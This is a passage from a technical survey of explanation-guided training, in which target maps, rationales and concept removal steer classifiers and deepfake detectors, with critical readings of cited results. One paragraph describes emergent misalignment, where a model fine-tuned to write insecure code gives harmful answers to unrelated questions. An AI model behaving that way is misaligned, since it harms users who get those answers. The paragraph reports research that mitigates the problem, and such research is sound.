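In a two-class model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, the gradient g for an irrelevant feature with weight w is (1 − 2p)w, where p is the predicted probability. The second term's penalty for that feature is λ₁(1 − 2p)²w². With w = 3, the penalty is 5.76λ₁ when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 0.5. It is strongest when the model is confident, unlike X-SHIELD's masking penalty, which was strongest when the model was unsure. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the weight,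 as intended, or by making predictions less confident, which works regardless of which features the annotator marked.

Ross and colleagues chose to penalize irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. The gradient should often be small for inputs far from the boundary between two classes.

The usual way to choose λ₁, by validation accuracy, favors networks that use the shortcut if the validation data also contain it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. A value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger one reduced accuracy to chance.

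One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a dataset with a planted shortcut. Every image has a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch's shade is 255 − 25y for digit y, so it reveals the label, while in the test images the shade is random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the annotations marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on normal MNIST.

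A second dataset joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either group could predict the label. Without the penalty, average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were missing at test time. When the penalty was applied to those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In both cases, the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was. A third test, on tiny coloured images, shows that a target map can also lower accuracy. Two rules separated the classes equally well, one based on the corner pixels and one on three pixels in the top row. Penalizing reliance on any pixels except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalizing reliance on the corners instead reduced accuracy when data were scarce, probably because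 the top-row rule was harder to learn.

Only some of the images need annotations. Ross and colleagues had to annotate about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from the corner rule to the other rule. When every training batch included some annotated images, 50 were enough.

They also propose a version for cases where nobody knows which features are irrelevant. This version trains one network, marks the features with the largest gradients, and trains a second network with a penalty on those features. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered normal accuracy, but after several repetitions the networks started using the patches again. A person still has to inspect the networks and decide which one relies on the right features.

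### Bounding boxes as targets

Drawing a box around each object in a photograph takes much less time than marking individual pixels. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested boxes on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding a localization term to the classification loss.

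A box around a bicycle also contains a lot of background, so the choice of localization term matters. The L1 loss measures the distance between the attribution map and the box at every pixel, which pushes the network to spread its attributions evenly over the whole box, including the background. Rao and colleagues instead propose the Energy loss, which rewards only the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the positive scores add up to 10 and 6 of that lies inside, the share is 60%, regardless of where in the box it falls.

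The Energy loss worked with very few annotated images. Annotating 25 images, 1% of the VOC training data, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by only 0.3 points. Annotating 10% gave results close to those from annotating every image. The Energy loss also worked with coarse boxes. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly changed its results but clearly worsened those of the L1 loss.

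These results used B-cos networks, which are designed so that their own weights provide the explanation. A guided B-cos network put 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 of 79.4%. The ordinary ResNet-50, guided at the input, reached at most 55.8%, where its F1 was 69.0%.

Some networks improved on both measures. In one variant of ResNet-50, localization rose by 7.2 points and F1 by 1.4. But across the many combinations of loss, penalty strength and training epoch that Rao and colleagues compared, F1 generally fell as localization rose. They point out that the test and training photographs come from the same source. If people often appear next to bicycles in both, a network that ignores the people loses a useful clue.

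### Transfer to new domains

Context is less reliable when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Zunino and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on about 25,000 COCO photographs in ten classes, using their periodic check of whether the map's peak falls on the outlined object. They then tested it on six kinds of image absent from its training data: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

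On new COCO photographs, accuracy was 62.04% with guidance and 61.87% without. Guidance improved accuracy in all six new domains, by a relative 2.56% on average. Average accuracy in those domains was about 51%, so the gain is roughly one percentage point. Guidance also helped when training already included random changes to colour and brightness, and when the source photographs came from PASCAL VOC.

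Zunino and colleagues did not compare the method with muting regions at random, although random muting alone gained 1.3 points on unfamiliar image styles in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Zunino and colleagues also asked crowd workers which network's maps better explained the presence of the object. The workers preferred the guided network's map for 887 of 1,321 images and the ordinary network's map for 209, and the rest were ties. However, the researchers had selected these images because the guided network localized the object better in them.

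### The random-target objection

The main challenge to this approach comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Such models often base their answers on the question alone. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes this by giving the training and test sets different distributions of answers. For example, "tennis" may be the usual answer to questions about sports in the training set but rare in the test set.

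Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised test accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train models to rely on the image regions that people consider important. HINT penalizes a model when its gradients rank the regions differently from a human attention map. SCR penalizes a model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalizes the model when a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct answer to the region that matters most.

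Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated this training with useless targets. One set inverted the human scores, so the model learned to look at irrelevant regions. Another assigned every region a random score, and a third redrew the random scores every epoch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQA v2 is the original dataset, where training and validation answers have similar distributions.

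| Target | HINT: VQA-CP test | SCR: VQA-CP test | HINT: VQA-CP training | SCR: VQA-CP training | HINT: VQA v2 validation | SCR: VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new each epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

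On the VQA-CP test set, statistical tests found no significant differences among training with human, wrong and random targets. Any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions or more.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to regularization. Every version fits the training data less closely than the unguided model and relies less on which answers are common in that data. This raises test accuracy when the test set has different common answers and lowers it when the common answers are the same, as in VQA v2.

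To check this explanation, they replaced the penalty with one that does not use the image regions. The new penalty trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, while the normal loss still rewards the right answer. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, as good as HINT and SCR.

Models trained on human targets based correct answers on a relevant region more often than models trained on the other targets. Even so, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. On VQA v2, HINT scored almost two points higher with human targets than with random ones, but still three points lower than with no guidance. SCR did no better with human targets than with random ones.

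This result means that a gain over an unguided network, even on out-of-distribution data, is weak evidence that the target itself helped. On VQA-CP, almost anything that makes a model rely less on memorized common answers can improve its score, and a random target can do that as well as a human one. Target maps may still help on other tasks, such as Decoy MNIST, where the network has to stop using one particular patch. Shrestha and colleagues recommend testing irrelevant and random targets and also reporting accuracy on the training data. They reason that a model that had learned to use the right regions should be able to do better on the test without doing much worse in training.

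### Tests that change the target

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) responds to this objection by training the model to do more than match a human map. The model must answer correctly from the important regions alone, become uncertain when those regions are missing, and keep its answer when unimportant regions change. Its attributions must also agree with the human ones. This training improved accuracy over strong baselines on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions.

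Ying and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible to people and faithful to the model, but not when they were only plausible. That would help explain the results of HINT and SCR. If an attribution map does not reflect what the network computes, training can correct the map without changing the evidence the network uses to answer.

An experiment by Rao and colleagues provides a stronger control than a random target, although they did not present it as one. They used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test set mixes birds and backgrounds. They trained one set of networks to recognize the bird, with the inside of the bounding box as the target, and another to recognize the background, with the outside as the target. Because bird and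 background always match in training, the two tasks use the same images and equivalent labels and differ only in the target.

The most informative test images show a waterbird on land. An unguided network chose the water class for 43.4% of them. With the Energy loss and boxes on 1% of the training images, that share rose to 56.1% when the target was the bird and fell to 37.2% when the target was the background. A general regularizing effect can't explain why the same penalty moved the answers in opposite directions depending on the target. The figures are averages over four runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points.

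Training with the target map still left much of the problem unsolved, however. The model correctly classified 56.1% of waterbirds on land, only slightly better than chance, and its overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%.

### Learned masks and poor targets

If the choice of target map matters, a bad map should do harm. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about targets from automatic segmentation. A general segmentation model is not designed for the classifier's task, so it may outline the sofa instead of the dog. The paper's method, ALIGN, trains a second small network, the masker, to produce the targets.

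The masker and the classifier take turns to learn. The masker produces a score between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and its main loss is

(probability from the kept part − probability from the rest − 1)²

where both probabilities are for the correct class. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the kept part and 0.2 when it sees only the rest, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains on the ordinary loss, a term that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the mask, and a term that encourages consistent predictions and maps on blends of two images from the same class.

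Hong and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on the four parts of VLCS, which cover five kinds of object, and on animal photographs from four camera-trap locations in the Terra Incognita dataset. They also tried replacing the learned mask with outlines from SAM, a segmentation model, and with the brightness of each pixel. The table gives in-distribution accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No target | SAM outlines | Pixel brightness | Learned mask |
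|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |
| Average | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 84.2 |

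SAM's outlines lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets. This supports the claim that poor targets do harm, but it contradicts the paper's summary of this table, in which both fixed targets improve on having none. The learned mask gained 1.4 points on average, but more than half of that gain came from Location 38. On VOC2007, it did no better than pixel brightness, which contains no information about which object matters.

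When Hong and colleagues trained on one part of VLCS and tested on another, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations and averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. The results varied widely, with a gain of 6.6 points when the model was trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, and a loss of 7.6 when it was trained on SUN09 instead.

ALIGN also lacks the main advantage of a human target. The masker learns from the same labels as the classifier, and its loss rewards it for finding whatever the classifier relies on. If that is a shortcut, a mask that selects it scores well, and nothing in the method identifies the feature as a shortcut.

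### Targets in adversarial training

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pixel brightness as the main target. It combines this with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. For each training image, the method constructs such changes and penalizes the network if they alter its prediction or its Grad-CAM map. A separate loss term pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, on the assumption that brightness roughly follows the outlines of objects.

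The greyscale explanation target did not cause the large gain in accuracy under attack that the paper emphasizes. Averaged over the same eight datasets, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 13% of attacked images correctly, the full method 56%, and the method without the target 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the version without the target is a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't need explanations.

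Training with the target map may improve accuracy on normal images. Accuracy rose from 74.05% to 78.74% on LabelMe and from 82.53% to 85.22% at Location 38, but it changed much less elsewhere and fell slightly at Location 46.

A further test varied the quality of the target, with networks trained on Caltech101 and tested on the other three parts of VLCS. (The table's caption names VOC2007 as the training set, but its figures match those for networks trained on Caltech101.)

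| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.11 | 34.66 | 48.01 |
| Full method, brightness with heavy noise | 36.86 | 37.42 | 40.96 |
| Full method, brightness with slight noise | 38.02 | 38.58 | 46.55 |
| Full method, brightness | 38.15 | 39.04 | 46.59 |
| Full method, human annotations | 40.19 | 45.44 | 56.80 |

Human annotations beat plain brightness by 6 points on average and heavily noisy brightness by 9. The four guided versions differ only in the target, so this is good evidence that a target's content can affect accuracy on unfamiliar images. The test does not include the full method without the target term, so it can't show whether a noisy target is worse than none, or how much of the gain over ordinary training comes from the method's other penalties.

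### Chest X-rays

Doctors' annotations are an obvious source of target maps in medicine. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used boxes that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays as targets. They trained DenseNet-121, a common image network, to detect each of seven conditions separately. They tried every combination of eight versions of the loss and four penalty strengths for each condition, which gave 224 trained networks.

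The penalty measures how much of the highest-scoring half of the Grad-CAM map lies outside the boxes. It applies only to X-rays that show the condition. As the penalty's weight rose from 0.25 to 1, median test accuracy stayed about level, but mean accuracy fell slightly and the spread widened, so strong guidance harmed some networks. Guidance lowered peak validation accuracy by about one point in the one comparison of training curves that Faruqui and Dubey describe in detail, which was for fluid around the lungs.

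A higher weight improved the maps on one measure and made them worse on two. More of the total attribution fell inside the boxes, but the maps touched fewer boxes, and a smaller share of the highest-scoring half lay inside them. The last result is odd because the penalty is supposed to increase that share.

A possible reason is that the formula counts each pixel as either in the top half or not, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the penalty exactly the same. Gradient descent then has no direction to follow. The penalty can work only if the training code uses a smoother version than the one in the paper. Faruqui and Dubey also did not train networks on randomly placed boxes, which would show whether the changes in the maps and in accuracy depend on the radiologists' knowledge.

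### Ranking features instead of marking regions

A target can also be a statement about the whole model, such as "blood pressure should matter more than age". Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (IGBO), train models to follow such rankings. IGBO scores each feature with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input to the actual one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. It converts the scores to shares of the total and penalizes the model when the gap between two features' shares is outside a chosen range.

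IGBO computes separate gradients for the prediction loss and this penalty instead of simply adding the two together. If the gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other before combining them. Suppose the gradient of the prediction loss is (1, 0) and that of the penalty is (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0, 0.5), and a small step against it leaves the prediction loss essentially unchanged. IGBO changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.25, 0.75). A small step against this average reduces both losses.

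The only experiment uses artificial data with ten features. A small neural network, the teacher, learned the task and provided the ranking. A linear model, the student, then learned the same task with or without the ranking. Over five runs, the student's mean squared error on validation data was 1,004 without the ranking and 292 with it. Fouladi and Rahmani conclude that interpretability constraints can improve accuracy.

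That conclusion does not follow from the results. The guided student matched the ranking no better than the unguided one, with penalties of 0.0005 and 0.0004 respectively. The paper suggests that the unguided student reached a poor local minimum, but a linear model with squared error has none.

More probably, the unguided student had not finished training. If it used the same settings as the teacher, it took about 3,840 steps and could change each weight by roughly 0.001 per step, or about 4 in total. The formula that generated the data requires weights of around 10. Training both students until their errors stopped falling would test this explanation, and training with a shuffled ranking would test whether the order of the features matters.

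### Words as targets

In text, the equivalent of an outlined object is a rationale, the set of words a person gives as the reason for a label. Ross and colleagues' loss function can use a rationale directly by marking every other word as irrelevant. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host", an annotator could instead mark just those two words as irrelevant.

Rationales are harder to use than outlines because words change each other's meaning. If an annotator marks only "hateful" in "this is not a hateful remark", the penalty discourages the model from using "not". Modern language models also represent each word as hundreds of numbers that mean little individually, so the training procedure has to combine their gradients into one score per word.

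On the newsgroup data, Ross and colleagues tried only the version without human rationales, in which each new network is penalized for relying on the previous network's most important features. The important words changed from one network to the next. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

A target can also list words that should not influence the answer. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied this in hate speech classifiers, which may call a comment toxic merely because it mentions a group. They examined words for race, gender and religion in two collections of online comments and compared 16 variants of common attribution methods. They measured bias in a single prediction by swapping the group mentioned and recording how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed, for example from 0.8 to 0.6.

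The attribution scores of these words were a good way to identify biased predictions and a useful training signal for reducing bias, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Methods that measured the overall size of a word's gradient detected bias much better than methods that averaged its values, because positive and negative values can cancel out in an average.

Making a model less sensitive to group words does not guarantee fairer results. Wang and colleagues added copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, a method that uses no explanations. For race, this cut the average change in BERT's predictions when the group is swapped from 3.17 to 0.50. But accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.8%, and the gap between comments about black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points in the false positive rate and from 10.0 to 18.5 points in the false negative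 rate. Penalizing the attribution of group words could have the same side effect, so evaluations of that penalty need to include error rates for each group.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Some unwanted behaviour in language models does not depend on particular words, so Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, choose targets from the model's internal concepts. They use interpretability tools to find directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable ideas, and people decide which of these ideas the model should not use for the task.

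During fine-tuning, the method removes each unwanted direction from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the list of activations, it replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model can't use the removed concept to lower its loss, so it has to learn the task another way. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the removal.

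One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the selected concepts made such answers about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the fine-tuning task. The training data stayed the same, and nobody had to annotate individual examples. But someone has to find the relevant direction and recognize it as unwanted before fine-tuning starts.

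## Explanation-guided training in detectors

Using a target map requires knowing where the evidence is. This is often unclear in detection, because new forgeries may leave different traces from earlier ones.

The traces are also faint. A face swap alters only a small part of a video, and a good one has no flaw that a viewer would notice. A network can therefore easily learn to rely on an irrelevant difference between the real and fake training videos, such as the background. Forgers and attackers keep changing their methods, so a detector will have to handle cases unlike any in its training data. Most of what it checks is genuine, so even a low false positive rate can mean many false accusations.

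Results on familiar forgeries, made with the same methods as those in the training data, can therefore differ greatly from results on unseen ones.

### Deepfake detection without explanations

The best recent deepfake detectors do well on unseen forgeries without using explanations. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called GenD on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real videos and altered versions of them. A version built on CLIP, a large pretrained image network, had an AUC of 0.980 on new videos from FaceForensics++. On unseen forgeries, its AUC was 0.960 for Celeb-DF v2, a set of celebrity face swaps, and 0.871 for DFDC, a large and varied set made for a detection contest.

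Yermakov and colleagues adjusted only 0.03% of the network's parameters. When they retrained the whole network, it quickly overfitted. They also found it essential to train on pairs of a real video and a fake made from it. Both videos show the same person in the same place, so the network can't use the background to tell them apart. The pairing removes some of the shortcuts that a target map is supposed to remove, without anyone having to draw a map.

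### Pointing the detector at the forged region

Before such pretrained networks were common, Du, Pentyala and colleagues (2019) tried to improve detection with target maps in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Locality-Aware AutoEncoder*. Their network compresses each image into 128 numbers. Half of these should be active for real images and half for fake ones, and the more active half determines the classification. A decoder is also trained to reconstruct the image from the 128 numbers, which encourages the network to preserve fine detail.

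After this first stage of training, Du and colleagues fine-tune the network with an extra loss term,

Σ [M(x) − G(x)]²

where M is the network's attribution map for a fake image x, and G is a mask that is 1 on altered pixels and 0 elsewhere. The sum runs over the pixels of the annotated images. If the map gives an altered pixel a value of 0.3, that pixel adds 0.49 to the loss.

Drawing masks is slow, so the method uses at most 800 of them. To choose which images to mask, it finds the ten feature maps that best predict the "fake" label and selects the fake images that activate them most strongly. Du and colleagues reason that these images contain the easy patterns that are least likely to carry over to other forgeries.

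The experiments covered three kinds of forgery. Each time, the detector was trained on one forgery method and tested on another. The table gives accuracy in percent. Half of the test images are real, so guessing would score 50%.

| Forgery | Familiar method | Unseen method | Best of six other detectors, unseen method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face manipulation | 96.80 | 68.06 | 61.54 |
| Changed facial attributes, such as hair colour | 99.67 | 62.11 | 50.08 |
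| Filled-in image regions | 98.94 | 64.42 | 61.34 |

For face manipulation, the same network without the map term scored 96.92% on the familiar method and 50.54% on the unseen one. Training with the target maps added 17.5 points on unseen forgeries with almost no loss on familiar ones, but the detector still misclassified about a third of the unseen images.

Annotating the selected images gave about 12 points more than annotating randomly selected ones, with correct masks in both cases. Du and colleagues did not train with masks in the wrong places, and in visual question answering, wrong targets had worked as well as human ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain depends on marking the forged region.

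The choice of loss weights is another concern. Du and colleagues write that they did not tune on the unseen images. Yet of the nine weight combinations they report, the one they chose had the highest accuracy on unseen forgeries, while six of the other eight did slightly better on familiar ones. When the map term's weight was cut to a tenth, accuracy on unseen forgeries was only 53.05%.

### Hiding the region the detector relies on

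Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection by Primary Region Regularization*, did the opposite and hid the regions that detectors use most. They had noticed that a detector trained on one face-swapping method relied mainly on the nose, while one trained on a method that alters speech movements relied on the lips. Neither region is reliable for detecting fakes made with other methods.

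Three ordinary detectors first produce Grad-CAM maps for the training images, and the method merges these into one map per image. During training, it blanks out a random share of the marked region in each image with a probability of 0.5, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. Because the maps are computed in advance, training slows by less than 4%.

Cheng and colleagues trained five networks on FaceForensics++ and tested them on three unseen collections: DFDC, Celeb-DF and DF-1.0, whose videos include added distortions. They also ran two controls, one that hid random rectangles and one that hid a randomly chosen facial feature, such as the mouth. The table gives the average AUC on the three unseen collections.

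| Network | Nothing hidden | Random rectangles | Random facial features | Regions marked by the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.586 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.673 |
| EfficientNet | 0.629 | 0.643 | 0.677 | 0.717 |
| VGG | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| F³-Net | 0.638 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.659 |

Hiding random rectangles accounts for 0.017 of the average gain of 0.061. Some rectangles missed the face, so they are a weak control. Hiding facial features avoids that problem and still did clearly worse than using the maps. This comparison is better evidence for guided hiding than most results on ordinary photographs.

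In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained each network on one of the five forgery methods in FaceForensics++ and tested it on all five. They averaged the results over the 25 combinations of network and forgery method used in training. With explanation-guided training, AUC fell slightly on the method used in training, from 0.992 to 0.989, and rose on the four unseen methods, from 0.598 to 0.622.

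Some individual scores were worse than guessing. An Xception network trained to detect fakes made with the Deepfakes method had an AUC of 0.289 on FaceSwap, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. Hiding the marked regions raised the AUC only to 0.303.

These results may also help explain the earlier disagreement over hiding important regions. Hiding them did the most harm in the CIFAR-100 experiment that used fixed masks and test images from the same source as the training images. Here the maps were also fixed, but the share of the marked region that was hidden changed every time, and the test forgeries were made with different methods from the training ones. When Cheng and colleagues hid the whole marked region every time, EfficientNet's average AUC fell from 0.717 to 0.682. Varying the mask therefore seems to matter even when the map stays the same.

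The baselines were weak by later standards. Even with guided hiding, EfficientNet's AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.707. A 2022 method that trains a similar network without explanations, on faces blended with altered copies of themselves, reached 0.932 on the same test collection in the comparison by Yermakov and colleagues. Scoring whole videos instead of single images accounts for part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

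In *On Visual Saliency Maps for Identifying Fidelity of Deepfake Detection Datasets*, Banerjee, Das and Agarwal (2025) trained six networks on ordinary images, then fine-tuned them on images that showed only the pixels with positive saliency scores. When EfficientNetV2 was fine-tuned on Celeb-DF with maps from Integrated Gradients, accuracy rose from 97.63% to 98.06% on Celeb-DF and from 64.83% to 69.38% on FaceForensics++.

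Their gains on a small set of faces edited in Photoshop were much larger. A network with only three convolutional layers improved from 71.97% to 96.00% on familiar images. But the test images seem to have been masked as well, and the shape of a mask may reveal what the first network predicted. They also did not compare their method with random masks or with the same amount of extra training on full images.

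### Human maps for synthetic faces

In a wholly synthetic face, every pixel is artificial, so there is no forged region to outline. *CYBORG* (2021) uses human judgments as the target map instead. People looked at faces, decided whether they were real, and marked the regions that influenced them. The target for each image is the average of the markings from people who answered correctly. The loss is

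0.5 · ‖human map − model map‖² + 0.5 · cross-entropy

The training set had only 919 real and 902 synthetic faces. The test set had 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generators. Only one of these generators, StyleGAN2, had also supplied training images.

Training with human maps improved the results of all four networks tested, and it worked better than ordinary training on seven times as many images. Automatic outlines of the face helped less than the human maps, so the location of the human markings seems to have contributed to the improvement. On images from familiar generators, the guided ResNet50 had higher validation accuracy throughout training.

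Adding the human maps to an existing detector raised its AUC from 0.554 to 0.591, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both cases, so the task remained hard. People were not especially good at it either, with a median accuracy of 69.2%.

### Map entropy

The human-guided networks also had more concentrated attribution maps. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, tested whether concentration alone would help. They measured it with entropy:

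H = −Σ s log s

Here s is the share of the map in each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, and the shares add up to 1. The entropy H ranges from 0, when one cell has the entire share, to log 49, or 3.89, when all 49 cells have equal shares. Raising e to the power H gives a rough count of the cells in use. Ordinary training produced an entropy of about 3.65, or 38 cells, and human-guided training about 3.30, or 27 cells. The human maps averaged 3.0, or 20 cells.

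Piland and colleagues then trained DenseNet-121 with several penalties on entropy. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs on the same six generators.

| Training | Uses the location of human markings | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.561 |
| Human maps | Yes | 0.636 |
| Match the average entropy of human maps | No | 0.710 |
| Minimize log entropy | No | 0.731 |
| Minimize entropy | No | 0.758 |
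| Human maps and minimize log entropy | Yes | 0.775 |

Training with human maps raised the AUC by 0.075, while minimizing entropy raised it by 0.197 without any information about where people looked. Combining human maps with an entropy penalty was 0.017 better than minimizing entropy alone, a difference smaller than either standard deviation (0.02 and 0.03). Most of the benefit here came from making the model's map more concentrated, regardless of location.

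SGDrop raised the accuracy of VGG networks by making their maps wider, so we can't conclude that wide or narrow maps are better in general. Piland and colleagues found that the best runs mostly had an entropy between 2.0 and 2.5, which corresponds to about 7 to 12 cells, and that pushing it lower usually reduced AUC. They found this range on the test data, so it may not hold for other generators. They give no separate score for familiar generators, so we don't know whether, or by how much, performance on those fell.

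### Using the maps for both classes

The human-map loss applies only to the map for the correct class, but a two-class classifier's output depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose the chin adds 3 to both the "synthetic" and "real" scores, while the eyes add 2 to the "synthetic" score and nothing to the "real" score. The map for "synthetic" marks the chin as most important, although only the eyes affect the classification.

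Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, therefore subtracted one map from the other and trained the difference to match the human map. On the synthetic faces, AUC was 0.651, up from 0.602 with the standard human-map loss. Training the two maps separately, one to match the human map and the other to match its inverse, gave the same result. These networks trained for 50 epochs instead of the 150 used in the entropy experiments, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

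The extra guidance did not help on chest X-rays, where training and test images came from the same source. AUC was 0.866 with the standard loss and between 0.855 and 0.857 with the three new versions of the loss. Results on fake irises were mixed. When one type of fake was left out of training, the score was 0.786 with the standard loss and between 0.752 and 0.790 with the new versions, with standard deviations of around 0.09.

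### The I-SPAI annotations

In *I-SPAI*, Hrvatič, Peer and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of human annotations for deepfakes. They made 2,880 fakes by blending real faces with altered copies of themselves. The 435 participants saw each fake next to the real image, chose the one they thought was fake, and marked suspicious areas on a 10 by 10 grid. They also said whether the problem was in the texture, the colour, the position of facial features or the boundary of the face.

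Hrvatič and colleagues compared several ways to use these annotations in an EfficientNet-B4 detector. One used the human-map loss from *CYBORG*. Another added a decoder that learned to predict the human map, somewhat as IMPACTX learned to predict SHAP maps, and passed its features to the classifier. The table gives AUC on unseen forgeries, and the average has a standard error of 0.006.

| Training | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC Preview | DFDC | FFIW | Average |
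|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.684 | 0.821 | 0.812 |
| Predict the type of flaw | 0.889 | 0.876 | 0.684 | 0.818 | 0.817 |
| Predict the human map, then classify | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.697 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Human-map loss | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.804 |

The human-map loss, which had helped with synthetic faces, now did slightly worse than the baseline. Most images had only about two annotations, so the maps were noisy. The baseline was also far stronger than the one in the synthetic-face experiments, which left less for guidance to correct.

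The best version's gain of 0.010 may not come from human perception. The baseline started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, whereas the versions in the other rows were further pretrained on blended faces. That pretraining alone raised the flaw-type version's average from 0.798 to 0.817. Without a baseline that has the same pretraining but no annotations, the comparison can't show whether the annotations helped. Hrvatič and colleagues give no scores for familiar forgeries.

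In these experiments, guidance helped most when the unguided detector performed near chance on unseen forgeries. No guided detector has matched GenD, but nobody has tried adding a target map to GenD under the same conditions.

### Removing features from intrusion and botnet detectors

Network intrusion detectors usually work with tables instead of images. Each row describes a connection between two computers, with columns such as duration, packet count and port. Botnet detectors use similar data to find machines that an attacker controls remotely. SHAP can rank the columns by importance, and the designer can then retrain the detector on only the highest-ranked ones, or without a column that looks like a shortcut. Either change can lower measured performance, but for different reasons.

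A column's rank usually comes from its average absolute SHAP value over all connections, so columns that matter only for rare attacks rank low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 connections belong to one type of attack, and a certain column changes the detector's score by 5 for those ten only. Its average is 0.005. A column that changes every score by 0.1 has an average twenty times larger, even if it never changes a classification. Retraining without the first column could make the detector miss all ten attacks but lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

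Deleting a shortcut can make a detector appear worse in testing. If all the botnet traffic in a dataset comes from one infected machine with an unusual network setting, a detector that uses this setting may catch 99% of the botnet traffic in a test set from the same recording. Without the setting, it may catch only 90%. But on another network, where infected machines have ordinary settings, a detector that relies on the unusual setting could miss nearly all the botnet traffic.

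A drop in the score can therefore mean that the designer removed real evidence or that the old score was too high. Testing on traffic from a different network would help distinguish the two, as would a random control with the same number of columns.

### A readable detector of AI-written text

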